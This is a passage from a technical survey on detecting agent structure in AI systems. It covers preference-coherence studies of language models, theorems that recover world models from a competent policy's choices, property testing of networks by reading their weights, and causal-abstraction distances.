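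Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are. Their main measure is strict: with 20 trials per point, a drop of a single trial anywhere on the curve counts as a failure. A base model without further training passed least often, at 10.1%, but the closest rising curve still explained 96% of the variation in its choices, about the same as for the model that passed most often. So a model can fail most of these checks and still be close to consistent, and the study's results don't rule out that these models are. It is harder to dismiss the finding that letting the smallest GPT-5.4 model reason before answering raised its pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2%, above both larger versions without reasoning.

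### What a consistent ranking leaves out

A program that always chooses whichever option comes first in the alphabet has perfectly consistent preferences. So does a table of about 3,800 bits that stores an arbitrary ranking of Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes. Both are at distance zero from the transitive tournaments. Neither has a world model or a planning process, and alphabetical order can hardly be called a goal.

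Mazeika and colleagues also looked for more than a ranking, using 20 small scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or bad outcome with some probability. The larger the model, the more its valuation of a starting situation depended on the likely outcomes. The effect disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic, which suggests that it depends on some knowledge of the world. Simple classifiers could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These results are evidence that the models represent the ranking internally, but not that they use it to plan.

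Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings affect what a model does. They first repeated the measurement on seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and the choices passed the transitivity checks. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the work won a competition. In one version the outcome was high in the model's ranking, and in the other it was low. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%.

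The models could have done better work, since their work won 76.8% of comparisons when they were directly urged to try harder. So a model can be very close to consistent preferences on a questionnaire without acting on them in another setting. The rankings may still guide action in other cases, because a promise of funding may be a weak incentive for a system that has no reason to believe it.

A system can also make pairwise choices without predicting the consequences of its own actions, and Nayebi's regret bound derives its evidence for a world model from the need for such prediction. Failing the checks also doesn't show that a system lacks agent structure. A system with a world model, a planning process and a representation of goals may still choose cyclically among options of similar value if it scores outcomes with a noisy estimate.

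## Recovering a world model by querying a policy

Consistent choices are weak evidence of a world model. Success at many different goals is better evidence, because a system that reaches them has to choose actions that suit how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea by proving that the choices of a capable policy determine the environment's transition probabilities, to within an error that shrinks as the policy gets better or handles longer tasks.

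People often cite the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) for a similar claim. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows that an agent which minimises the entropy of its environment has a deterministic policy, and that policy may take the same action in every state. Richens and colleagues point out that this is much weaker than the usual reading, that anything which controls a system well must in some sense be a model of it.

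### Goals, depth and failure rate

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. A fixed table gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action. Every state is reachable from every other, and the policy sees the current state.

A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, and the length of the list is the goal's *depth*. Each sub-goal names some states or actions that the policy must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal may also join several lists with "or", and its depth is then the length of the longest list. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

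The policy maps a history and a goal to an action. It has *failure rate* δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. For example, if δ is 0.5 and the best possible policy would succeed 60% of the time, this policy must succeed at least 30% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing else about the policy, such as how it works or whether its preferences are rational.

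### How a switch reveals a probability

Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.3. We don't know this number and want to recover it from the robot's choices. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- start by turning left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times;
- start by turning right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

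The robot's first move commits it to one alternative. It can always complete ten pushes because it has no deadline and can get back to the door from anywhere, so its chance of success depends only on how often the door opens.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Left |
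| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 3, so we estimate the probability as 3/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the worse alternative whenever that alternative's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It may therefore move either way at k = 2 and k = 3, so it may switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, and the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

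The general proof follows the same steps. Let p be the transition probability and X the number of successes in N attempts, with mean Np and standard deviation σ = √(Np(1 − p)). Suppose the policy prefers "more than k − 1" to its alternative, but prefers "at most k" when the threshold is k. The first preference implies that Pr(X ≥ k) is at least 1 − δ times Pr(X < k), so

Pr(X ≥ k) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

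By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, X is t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²). Combining the two gives k ≤ Np + σ/√(1 − δ). The other preference gives the matching lower limit. Dividing by N, we get an error of at most √(p(1 − p)/(N(1 − δ))). Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the outcome, and the opening move adds one more. The depth is therefore n = 2N + 1, which gives the published bound:

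error ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.5 and depth n = 101, which allows 50 attempts, the error bound is 0.071 at δ = 0 and 0.1 at δ = 0.5. The true errors are smaller. Under the exact binomial probabilities, an optimal policy switches at 25, so the estimate is exactly 0.5. A policy with δ = 0.5 switches somewhere from 23 to 27, so the estimate is off by at most 0.04. Greater depth can make up for poor performance. A policy that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate has the same bound of 0.071 if it does so up to depth 1,001.

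The bound is least informative about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, depth 101 and δ = 0, it allows an error of 0.0045, more than four times the probability. A highly competent policy can therefore still act as if such a transition were impossible.

### How many goals the method needs

The theorem assumes competence on every goal of depth n, but its proof uses only about N goals for each transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions, so N = 50 attempts per goal would require 100,000 goals. Richens and colleagues mention that a binary search finds the policy's switching point faster. It takes 6 queries per transition, or 12,000 in all. The search works even if the policy's answers go back and forth near the switching point, because the proof needs only one neighbouring pair of answers that change in the right direction.

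The goals are complicated, though. Written out as alternatives, the goal "at most k successes or more than k" in 50 attempts covers all 2^50 (about a quadrillion) possible sequences of success and failure.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten agents for each amount, and queried them with goals of depth 10 to 600. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

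| Goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every depth, every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still recovered good models from the better-trained agents, whose average regret was low. This suggests the theorem's assumption is stronger than necessary.

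However, these agents were model-based. Each had estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with the estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a world model that the experimenters built in, but it doesn't test whether capable agents acquire one. Deeper goals seem to recover the agent's own estimates more precisely, including their mistakes, which fits the levelling-off in the table. With 100 state–action pairs, 10,000 steps give about 100 samples of each, so a frequency estimate of a probability of 0.2 is off by about 0.03 on average. With 2,000 steps, it is off by about 0.07.

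*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides evidence from agents trained without a model. The agents learned to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to one of four targets. Each used a network that estimates the reward each action will lead to, and the researchers extracted a world model from those estimates. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This result is closer to what the theorem predicts, although the reward estimates contain more information than the actions alone.

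### Why short-sighted agents don't need a model

At depth 1 the bound divides by zero and implies nothing. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no method can do better at this depth. They consider *myopic* agents, whose goals are all to reach one of a set of states at the next step. An optimal myopic policy only has to pick, for each set of states, an action most likely to reach it. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal whatever that effect is, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for a given transition probability.

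A myopic policy's choices still rank the actions. If the policy goes left to reach state 3, then left is at least as likely as right to lead there, but the choice doesn't reveal how likely either is. Longer goals do reveal this, because "at most k times in N attempts" gives the policy a numerical scale for judging an uncertain event.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed a deterministic policy and a fully observable environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions.

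A policy that chooses at random must have a failure rate below 1/2. The reason is that a policy could pick its first move by flipping a coin and then pursue that alternative as well as possible. It would succeed half the time on every either-or goal, which is at least half the best possible rate, but its choices would reveal nothing. Below 1/2, the policy has to favour the better alternative whenever the two chances differ enough. For N attempts, Cifuentes's error bound is

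√(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

With p = 0.5 and N = 50, this gives 0.11 at δ = 0 and 0.18 at δ = 0.4, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2.

The same bound holds when the policy sees only partial or unreliable observations of the state, even if every state looks the same. The policy can complete the attempts without knowing where it is, because even if it moves at random, it will eventually visit the right state and take the right action N times. It needs to know p only to make the first move correctly. The goals also refer to hidden states, so the policy may achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals refer only to observations wouldn't need to know the hidden probabilities, and that penalising slow success might make the result false. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive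 World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead recover how the environment's observations behave, assuming that an experimenter can restart the environment and repeat histories.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals so that each has just two alternatives, such as one success or s failures in a row. If the success probability p is 0.3, an optimal policy chooses three failures in a row (probability 0.343) over one success, but chooses one success over four failures in a row (0.240). From these two choices, we can infer that p lies between 0.276 and 0.318. Comparing longer runs narrows the range. For deterministic policies with δ below 1/2, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, whereas the original bound shrinks as 1/√n.

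The improvement comes from how quickly the probabilities change. Lengthening a run by one success multiplies its probability by p, so a given failure rate can move the switching point by only a fixed number of steps. When the goals count successes instead, the two probabilities change slowly near the middle, so the same failure rate can move the switching point by about √N steps.

If p is 0.5, these simpler goals make the policy choose between a run of about 50 successes and a run of about 50 failures, each with a probability near 10⁻¹⁵, so nobody could check by observation that a policy is competent at them. The faster rate also takes effect only at large depths. For an optimal policy and N = 50, Cifuentes's bound is 0.16, compared with 0.071 from the original theorem.

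### Average regret and memory

Nayebi replaces the requirement of competence on every goal with a limit on average regret. The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose the two sides of a bet win with probabilities 1/2 + m and 1/2 − m, where m is the *margin*, and the policy picks the worse side with probability w. Measured as a fraction of the best success rate, its regret is exactly

δ = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

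For a bet with chances of 0.8 and 0.2, the margin is 0.3 and the factor multiplying w is 0.75. A regret of 0.03 then means the policy picks the wrong side 4% of the time. If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, a policy that is always wrong has a regret of only 0.04, so low regret is weak evidence that a policy picks the right side of a nearly even bet.

This lemma supplies one half of the template for approximate selection theorems, the inequality that makes failed checks cost performance. For bets with a margin of at least γ, the share of wrong answers is at most the regret divided by c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Nayebi then converts the share of wrong answers into a bound on the recovered model. If δ̄ is the average regret over all transitions and all values of k, the average error is at most

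t/√N + δ̄/c + O(1/N), where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)),

for any γ between 0 and 1/2. With γ = 0.25, N = 10,000 and an average regret of 0.02, the two main terms add up to 0.047. At N = 50 they add up to 0.27, which is too weak to be useful.

More attempts don't reduce the term δ̄/c. Some such term is unavoidable, because a policy with an average regret of 2% may be completely wrong about 2% of the transitions. The binary search is also riskier here, since one wrong answer early can send it to the wrong half of the range, whereas Nayebi's estimate uses the answers for every k.

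When the state is hidden, Nayebi has the policy bet on future observations, such as whether a light will come on after three given actions. Low average regret means that the policy rarely picks the much less likely side of a bet. These bets don't reveal the probabilities, because an optimal policy bets the same way whether the light has a 60% or a 90% chance of coming on. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi has the policy choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With K lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced and average regret δ̄, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). Ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01 give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.15.

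The same lemma yields a theorem about memory. Take two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, both with a margin of at least γ. If the policy's memory is in the same state after both, it must bet the same way and will be wrong in one of them. If we draw pairs of histories and bets at random and this happens in a share q of the draws, the average regret is at least qc/2. For γ = 0.3 and q = 0.1, that is 0.0375. A policy with less regret must distinguish more of these histories in its memory, which is part of what people mean by having beliefs about a hidden state.

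Nayebi's policies receive each bet as an input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that have no such input and observe only their own history, so anything they know about the environment must be in their memory. This setup probably better describes an agent that has to work out its situation for itself.

### The causal forerunner

Richens and Everitt introduced the method of switching points in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). Their agents face changes in the environment instead of new goals. They proved that an agent with low regret under a wide range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its score.

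Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the proof with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. A hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α and increases α until the agent changes treatments. The experimenter knows the agent's utility function, so the value of α at which the agent switches gives an equation for the treatments' effects. For small regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change the experimenter has made, and that its decision doesn't affect the environmental variables that determine its score.

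Adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. If two features of the state change at the same step, the transition probabilities may not determine which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan optimally with those probabilities without ever knowing which feature is the cause.

### What testing would add

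The algorithms in these theorems assume that the policy is competent and extract a world model from it. They aren't testers, because a tester has to work for any policy and distinguish competent policies from incompetent ones.

If the promise is false, the extraction algorithm still outputs a model. A policy that always chooses "at most k" has every switching point at zero, so the algorithm estimates every transition probability as zero. This error is easy to spot because the probabilities of an action's outcomes should add up to 1. A policy that plans perfectly for an imaginary environment is harder to catch, because its answers yield a consistent model of that environment. Richens and colleagues treat this as a possible use of their algorithm. If we assume only that the policy is nearly optimal according to its own world model, the algorithm recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

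*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that any policy not competent in the real environment would be competent under some other set of transition probabilities. The policy's behaviour alone can't show which set is real, so somebody has to check the recovered model against the environment.

A tester of competence can't rely on queries to the policy, because a policy can be optimal in one environment and fail in another. The tester should accept it in the first and reject it in the second, but the policy gives the same answers in both.

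Queries can test the weaker property that the answers are consistent, meaning that each transition has a single switching point. The tests and counts that follow are constructed from standard property-testing arguments and are not published results. Each check picks a transition and a value of k at random, finds the transition's switching point by binary search (6 queries when N is 50), then queries the policy at k and rejects if the answer is inconsistent with that switching point. If making the policy consistent would require changing at least 10% of its answers, each check fails with probability at least 0.1, so 20 checks all pass with probability at most 0.12. The 20 checks take 140 queries in total, however many states the environment has.

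An optimal policy always passes this test, but a competent one may not. With p = 0.5, N = 50 and δ = 0.5, a competent policy can give either answer at four values of k, and its answers may switch back and forth across those values. Reliably accepting such a policy would require a tolerant version of the test.

Testing whether the recovered model is accurate requires samples from the environment. In the earlier example with 20 states, 5 actions and goals of depth 101, every recovered probability is within 0.1 of the true value if δ is at most 0.5.

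1. Pick 20 state–action pairs at random and extract the probabilities of all 20 next states for each. This takes 2,400 queries to the policy.
2. In the real environment, take each of those actions about 1,800 times in the corresponding state and record where it leads.
3. Reject if any recorded frequency differs from the recovered probability by more than 0.15.

By Hoeffding's inequality, all 400 frequencies are within 0.05 of the true probabilities at least 90% of the time, so the test accepts a competent policy with probability at least 0.9. If at least 10% of the pairs have a recovered probability that is wrong by more than 0.2, the 20 picks miss all of these pairs with probability at most 0.12, so the test rejects with probability at least 0.78.

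The test uses about 36,000 samples from the environment. With about 188,000, we could estimate every transition probability to within 0.05 without using the policy. Extraction is therefore not very useful for learning about an environment we can sample freely. It is useful for finding out what the policy has learned, or for learning about environments where samples are hard to get. The test's advantage also grows with the size of the environment, because it needs only 20 pairs however many the environment has.

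Even a policy that passes may not be competent, because extraction uses only its first action. A policy that always makes the right first move and then stands still achieves none of the goals, but the algorithm recovers a perfect model from it. We have to run a policy to find out whether it achieves its goals. About 360 runs on randomly chosen goals are enough to estimate its average success rate to within 0.05 with probability at least 2/3. Each run involves up to 50 attempts, plus the steps needed to return between them.

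Random runs can't confirm that the failure rate is at most δ on every goal, since a policy might fail on only one of the 100,000 goals. But sampling can estimate average regret, so Nayebi's version of the theorem is a better basis for a tester, although its bounds are weaker.

Testing a random policy takes more queries, because each query returns one sampled action and the algorithms need each action's probability. Levine lists a version of this problem as open for the causal theorem, asking how many sampled actions it takes to recover the model to a given accuracy.

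### Whether the system represents and uses the model

The main objection to reading these theorems as results about structure is that a model we compute from a system's behaviour may not exist as a separate thing inside the system. For example, we could recover an accurate world model from a look-up table that only retrieves the right answer for each of the 100,000 diagnostic goals.

Richens and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the theorem proves the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". They reply that the encoding still matters. In a neural network the policy is a function of the internal activations, so the activations must contain at least as much information about the environment as the policy does. Their algorithm also involves no training. When researchers train a second network to decode a world model from an agent's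 activations, it can be unclear whether the knowledge came from the agent or the decoder.

They are also more interested in the limits of AI systems than in their structure. If an environment is too complex for anyone to learn an accurate model of it, no agent can reliably achieve long-term goals there. That conclusion holds however the agent stores its knowledge, so the objection doesn't affect it. The objection is much more serious for the agent structure problem, which is about how the system works. Levine says the causal theorem leaves open whether the model is represented inside the agent, and Harwood and colleagues say the same about their count of n log₂ m bits.

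The proofs require little structure, as the following system shows. It stores one switching point for each of the 2,000 transitions, which takes about 11,300 bits. When it receives one of the either-or goals, it looks up the relevant switching point, compares it with k, makes the corresponding first move and then acts at random. By Cifuentes's argument, the random actions complete all 50 attempts with probability 1, so the system is optimal on every goal that the original proof uses. Its table of switching points is a reasonable world model, but it has no planning process because it never uses the table to predict where a series of actions would lead.

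This system would fail at most other goals of depth 101, and the theorem as stated assumes competence at all of them. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. No table could hold answers for all of them, and a short program that handled them all might well have to plan. A theorem showing that it must plan would need to assume the full range of goals and a limit on the program's length, as in Altair's formalism, but nobody seems to have proved one. For now, the evidence that trained systems plan comes from looking inside particular networks.

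The theorem about memory has a similar limit. It shows which histories a system must distinguish, but a system can meet that requirement by recording its entire history, without holding any beliefs. Nayebi also derives "informational modularity", which means that if the bets fall into separate groups, low regret requires the memory to keep the distinctions that matter within each group. The memory may still mix them all together in one representation, so this is much weaker than the separation of world model and search process that Wentworth requires.

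None of these theorems shows that a system represents its own goals. The theorems about transition probabilities and bets take the goal as an input, and the causal theorem assumes that the experimenter already knows the agent's utility function. A trained system may have goals that nobody gave it and nobody knows. Levine notes that recovering both the goals and the world model from behaviour is impossible without further assumptions, because many pairs of goals and models lead to the same behaviour. For example, a robot that never opens a certain door may believe the door is locked, or it may have no interest in what is behind the door.

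## Measuring distance inside the system

Looking inside the robot might show what it believes about the door. It is also the only way to tell a planner from a lookup table that always gives the same actions. Comparing the insides of two systems requires a *structural distance*, which measures how much of one system's internal description must change to turn it into the other. For a neural network, the simplest description is the list of its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit influences the next.

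### Testing a network by reading its weights

*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) provides the closest formal model. Its tester queries a network's weights without running the network. The basic network has n binary inputs, m hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on 0 otherwise. The output unit computes a weighted sum of these values, and the network returns 1 if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. All weights lie between −1 and 1.

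A network is *(ε, δ)-close* to a property if changing at most a fraction ε of the weights in each layer can make it agree, on all but a fraction δ of inputs, with some function that has the property; otherwise it is (ε, δ)-far. Distance therefore has a structural part, ε, and a behavioural part, δ, which counts every input equally. Czumaj and Sohler include δ because the relation between weights and function is so complex that they saw little hope of results without it.

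Even a property as simple as returning 0 on every input is hard to check exactly. A network with just three hidden units can encode a list of whole numbers and return 1 only on inputs that split the list into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard. Checking the property approximately is much easier, and the tester does this in three steps.

1. Pick s inputs and t hidden units at random, and read the weights that connect them to each other and to the output.
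2. Scale up the output total of this small network to match the full one, then subtract εnm/16.
3. Reject if any setting of the s inputs still gives a positive total, and accept otherwise.

For a fixed error probability, the tester needs on the order of ln²(1/ε)/ε⁶ queries, however large the network is.

The proof uses a repair procedure like the one an approximate selection theorem for agents would need. Suppose no input brings the total above εnm/8. The procedure picks a fraction ε of the hidden units, choosing ones that raise the total, and sets their incoming weights to 1 and their outgoing weights to −1. If there are too few such units, it instead sets the outgoing weights of all of them to 0, and the total can never be positive. Otherwise, each repaired unit now subtracts the number of ones in the input from the total. Nearly every input has more than n/4 ones, so on nearly every input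 the total drops by at least εnm/8 and the network returns 0. The original network was therefore close to the zero function.

A network far from the zero function therefore has some input with a total above εnm/8, and the random sample estimates that total closely enough for the test to reject the network. A network that computes the zero function very probably passes. Any setting of the sampled inputs, with the other inputs at 0, is also an input to the full network, so only sampling error could make the total positive.

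The tester is unusable with the constants in the proof, which Czumaj and Sohler didn't try to optimise. For ε = 0.1 and an error probability of 1/3, it would need about 10²² queries, more than the number of weights in any network. They also extend the tester to any fixed number ℓ of hidden layers, where the number of queries grows roughly as 1/ε^(8ℓ), and leave tolerant testing in this model as an open problem.

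Reading a network's weights can reveal things that running it would almost never show. Czumaj and Sohler construct a network in which one group of inputs raises the total and a second group, with twice as many inputs and twice the weight on each, lowers it. The network returns 1 only if the first group contains more than twice as many ones as the second. With 300,000 inputs and groups of 10,000 and 20,000, this happens for fewer than one random input in 10⁵⁴⁰. The network is still (ε, δ)-far from the zero function for a suitable ε and an extremely small δ. As n grows with ε fixed, the number of random inputs needed rises exponentially, while the number of weights the tester reads stays the same. A system that plans only after very rare histories would be similarly hard to detect by sampling its behaviour.

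However, the tester's advantage disappears when some inputs matter more than others and nobody knows which. In this distribution-free version of the problem, Czumaj and Sohler prove that even testing for the zero function requires on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries for every constant k, which is nearly n when k is large.

The case k = 2 shows why. The input units are divided into secret pairs, and every input that occurs in practice switches on exactly one pair. Half the hidden units raise the total and half lower it. In the first version of the network, each raising unit has independent random weights of 1 or −1. In the second, each raising unit gives both members of a pair the same random weight. A pair then produces an average value of 1 in a raising unit instead of 1/2, because the unit passes on a sum of 2 but turns a sum of −2 into 0. The lowering units average about 0.56 in both versions.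 So the first version very probably returns 0 on every input, while the second returns 1 on the inputs that occur. The weights look equally random in both versions until the tester happens to read both members of a pair, which takes on the order of √n queries.

For agents, this is discouraging, because the histories that matter most are usually the ones that come up in practice.

### A capable network next to a trivial one

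Czumaj and Sohler also prove that every network of the basic kind is close to one of two trivial functions: the zero function, or the OR function, which returns 1 on every input except the one made up entirely of zeros. The theorem holds if δ is at most 1/2 and ε is at least both 1/m and

2√(ln(2/δ)/n).

For 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, this is 0.046. So with at least 22 hidden units, changing 4.6% of the weights in each layer is enough to make any such network return the same answer on 99% of inputs. With a million inputs, 0.46% is enough.

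The proof starts from the network's average total over all inputs. If the average is positive, take a fraction ε of the hidden units that don't raise the total and set all their incoming and outgoing weights to 1. This raises the average by at least εnm/2. Random variation between inputs is only on the order of m√n, so the total is now positive on nearly every input. If the average is zero or negative, the opposite change pushes it down. (If too few units are available to change, an even simpler edit works.)

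Suppose the network is a policy that chooses between two actions. However good the policy is, a small edit can make it take the same action after almost every history. Similarly, a programmer can make a chess program always return the same move by adding one line at the top. That line bypasses the rest of the program without removing any of it, so we learn very little about how the program works from the fact that the edit is small.

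The theorem also creates a problem for reference sets. A planner will always take action 1 if it has one suitable goal, and always take action 0 if it has another. If the reference set includes a network for each of these policies, and we count any network that computes the same function as a member, then every network is close to the set. A theorem that good performance implies closeness to agents would then be true only because every network is close, regardless of performance. Excluding constant policies would block this argument, but a large network might still have room for a small planner in 1% of its weights.

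Measuring the total size of the changes, instead of counting them, would help only if most weights are small compared with the maximum. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and depends on counting all inputs equally.

Czumaj and Sohler reply to the worry that their model is unnatural by pointing to dense graphs. Every large graph is close to being connected and also close to being disconnected, because changing a few edges can make it either one. Yet property testing still gives useful results for other properties of graphs. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it applies to agency only if agency is one of those other properties.

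Their measure also fails the triangle inequality, in the sense that two networks can both be close to computing the same function but far from each other. Czumaj and Sohler accept this because it is true throughout property testing. For example, two graphs can both be close to 3-colourable without resembling each other. Similarly, very different networks can compute the zero function, so two networks that are close to computing it need not be similar.

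If we fix δ, the smallest sufficient ε is the ordinary distance from the network to the set of networks that compute nearly the right function. Changing a share η of the weights in each layer therefore changes this distance by at most η. Small changes to a system can't turn a near-agent into something far from every agent, which is the guarantee we would want from a structural distance.

### Counting bits of program

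Altair hoped to measure structural distance in bits, using algorithmic information theory. Let K(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. A standard distance between two programs x and y is the larger of K(y | x) and K(x | y). The consequences for agents described below follow from these definitions and don't come from a published paper.

The distance between a system x and an agent has to count both K(agent | x), the length of the shortest program that produces the agent from x, and K(x | agent), the length of the shortest program that does the reverse. If the shortest agent in the reference set takes 10,000 bits, a program can ignore x and write out that agent, so K(agent | x) alone would put every system, from a thermostat to the largest language model, within about 10,000 bits of an agent. Taking the larger of the two avoids this, because a short agent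 contains too little information to reconstruct a large trained network. The reference set must then include agents with large world models, or a system that plans with a great deal of knowledge will be far from every agent.

Even the two-way distance can be small between a planner and a look-up table of its behavior. Given the planner, a short program can produce the table by running the planner after every possible history and recording what it does. Given the table, a program of at most 10,000 bits can write the planner. The two are therefore only about 10,000 bits apart, even if the table has a trillion rows. A cap on the length of the system itself would exclude the table.

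Limiting the conversion's running time would put the table far from the planner, because no program can write out a trillion rows quickly. The limit would also make the distance computable in principle, by trying all short programs, though the search would take exponentially long.

Without a time limit on the programs, no algorithm can compute K. Finding a short program gives an upper bound, but we can't in general prove that no shorter one exists. So we could sometimes show that a system is close to an agent, but hardly ever that it is far from all of them, which is what a tester needs in order to reject.

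The distance also depends on the programming language. If an interpreter for language B takes 5,000 bits in language A, then distances in A exceed those in B by at most about 5,000 bits. That is negligible for a network with billions of weights, but it could reverse any comparison between small programs.

### Swapping parts of a computation

Counting changes to weights or code ignores what the parts do. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a detailed system implements a simpler algorithm, compares parts by their effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched. The answer is yes for a pair of circles and a pair of squares, and also for a circle with a square and a star with a moon. A natural algorithm first works out whether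 each pair matches, then compares the two results.

*Interchange interventions* can test whether a network works this way. We run the network on one input, but replace some of its internal activations with the values they take on another input. We make the same replacement for the corresponding variable in the algorithm, then check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For example, suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the correct answer is no. If we replace the algorithm's variable for "the first pair matches" with its value from an input where the first pair differs, the algorithm's answer becomes yes. A network that implements the algorithm should also switch to yes when we replace the corresponding activations.

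The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Subtracting it from 1 gives the distance from the network to the algorithm, and the distance to a set of algorithms is the smallest distance to any algorithm in the set. For a fixed choice of parts, about 360 random swaps give a good estimate, as with a policy's success rate. With only two possible answers, an accuracy near 0.5 may be no better than guessing.

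Unlike behavioural distance, this measure can distinguish between systems that always act alike. It might also settle the question about the robot. We could copy the belief that the door is unlocked from another run into the robot. If the robot then heads for the door, it wanted something on the other side. If it still ignores the door, it probably has no interest in what is there.

To make the swaps, we need to know which parts of the network correspond to which variables. A hand-built network may have separate units for each variable, but in trained networks, information about one variable is usually spread across many units that also carry other information. Geiger and colleagues report that no group of units in a trained network matched the variables in the pairs task, but that they found a match after rotating the space of activations. An *alignment map* is a reversible transformation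 of this kind. Researchers train the map so that the swaps give the predicted answers, then measure the accuracy on new inputs.

A system can agree with an algorithm under interventions without having a separate place for each of the algorithm's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes such agreement from constructive abstraction, which also requires dividing the low-level variables into blocks, one for each variable in the algorithm, with any remaining variables left over. This stricter notion is closer to Wentworth's requirement that the world model and the search process be separate subsystems. But if an alignment map is applied first, the blocks are parts of the transformed activations and may not be recognisable parts of the network.

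### When every network matches every algorithm

The distance depends on which alignment maps we allow. A larger choice of maps can only lower it, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction it falls to zero for almost any network and algorithm. They make five assumptions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
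- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- every layer can produce any of the possible outputs, given the right activations;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the theorem holds because each layer's activations identify the input exactly. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables from it, and set new activations that make the rest of the network produce the desired answer. The map then performs the computation that the network was supposed to perform.

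With unrestricted maps, a network that copies a planner's actions by looking them up, but otherwise meets the assumptions, would be at distance zero from the planner. The structural distance would then fail to separate systems that act alike, just as the behavioural distance did, which would be a serious flaw for the agent structure problem.

The experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to over 99% accuracy on the pairs task. With linear maps, the match to the natural algorithm got much worse in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

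Further experiments used the Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in these experiments the problem also occurred in networks that could not.

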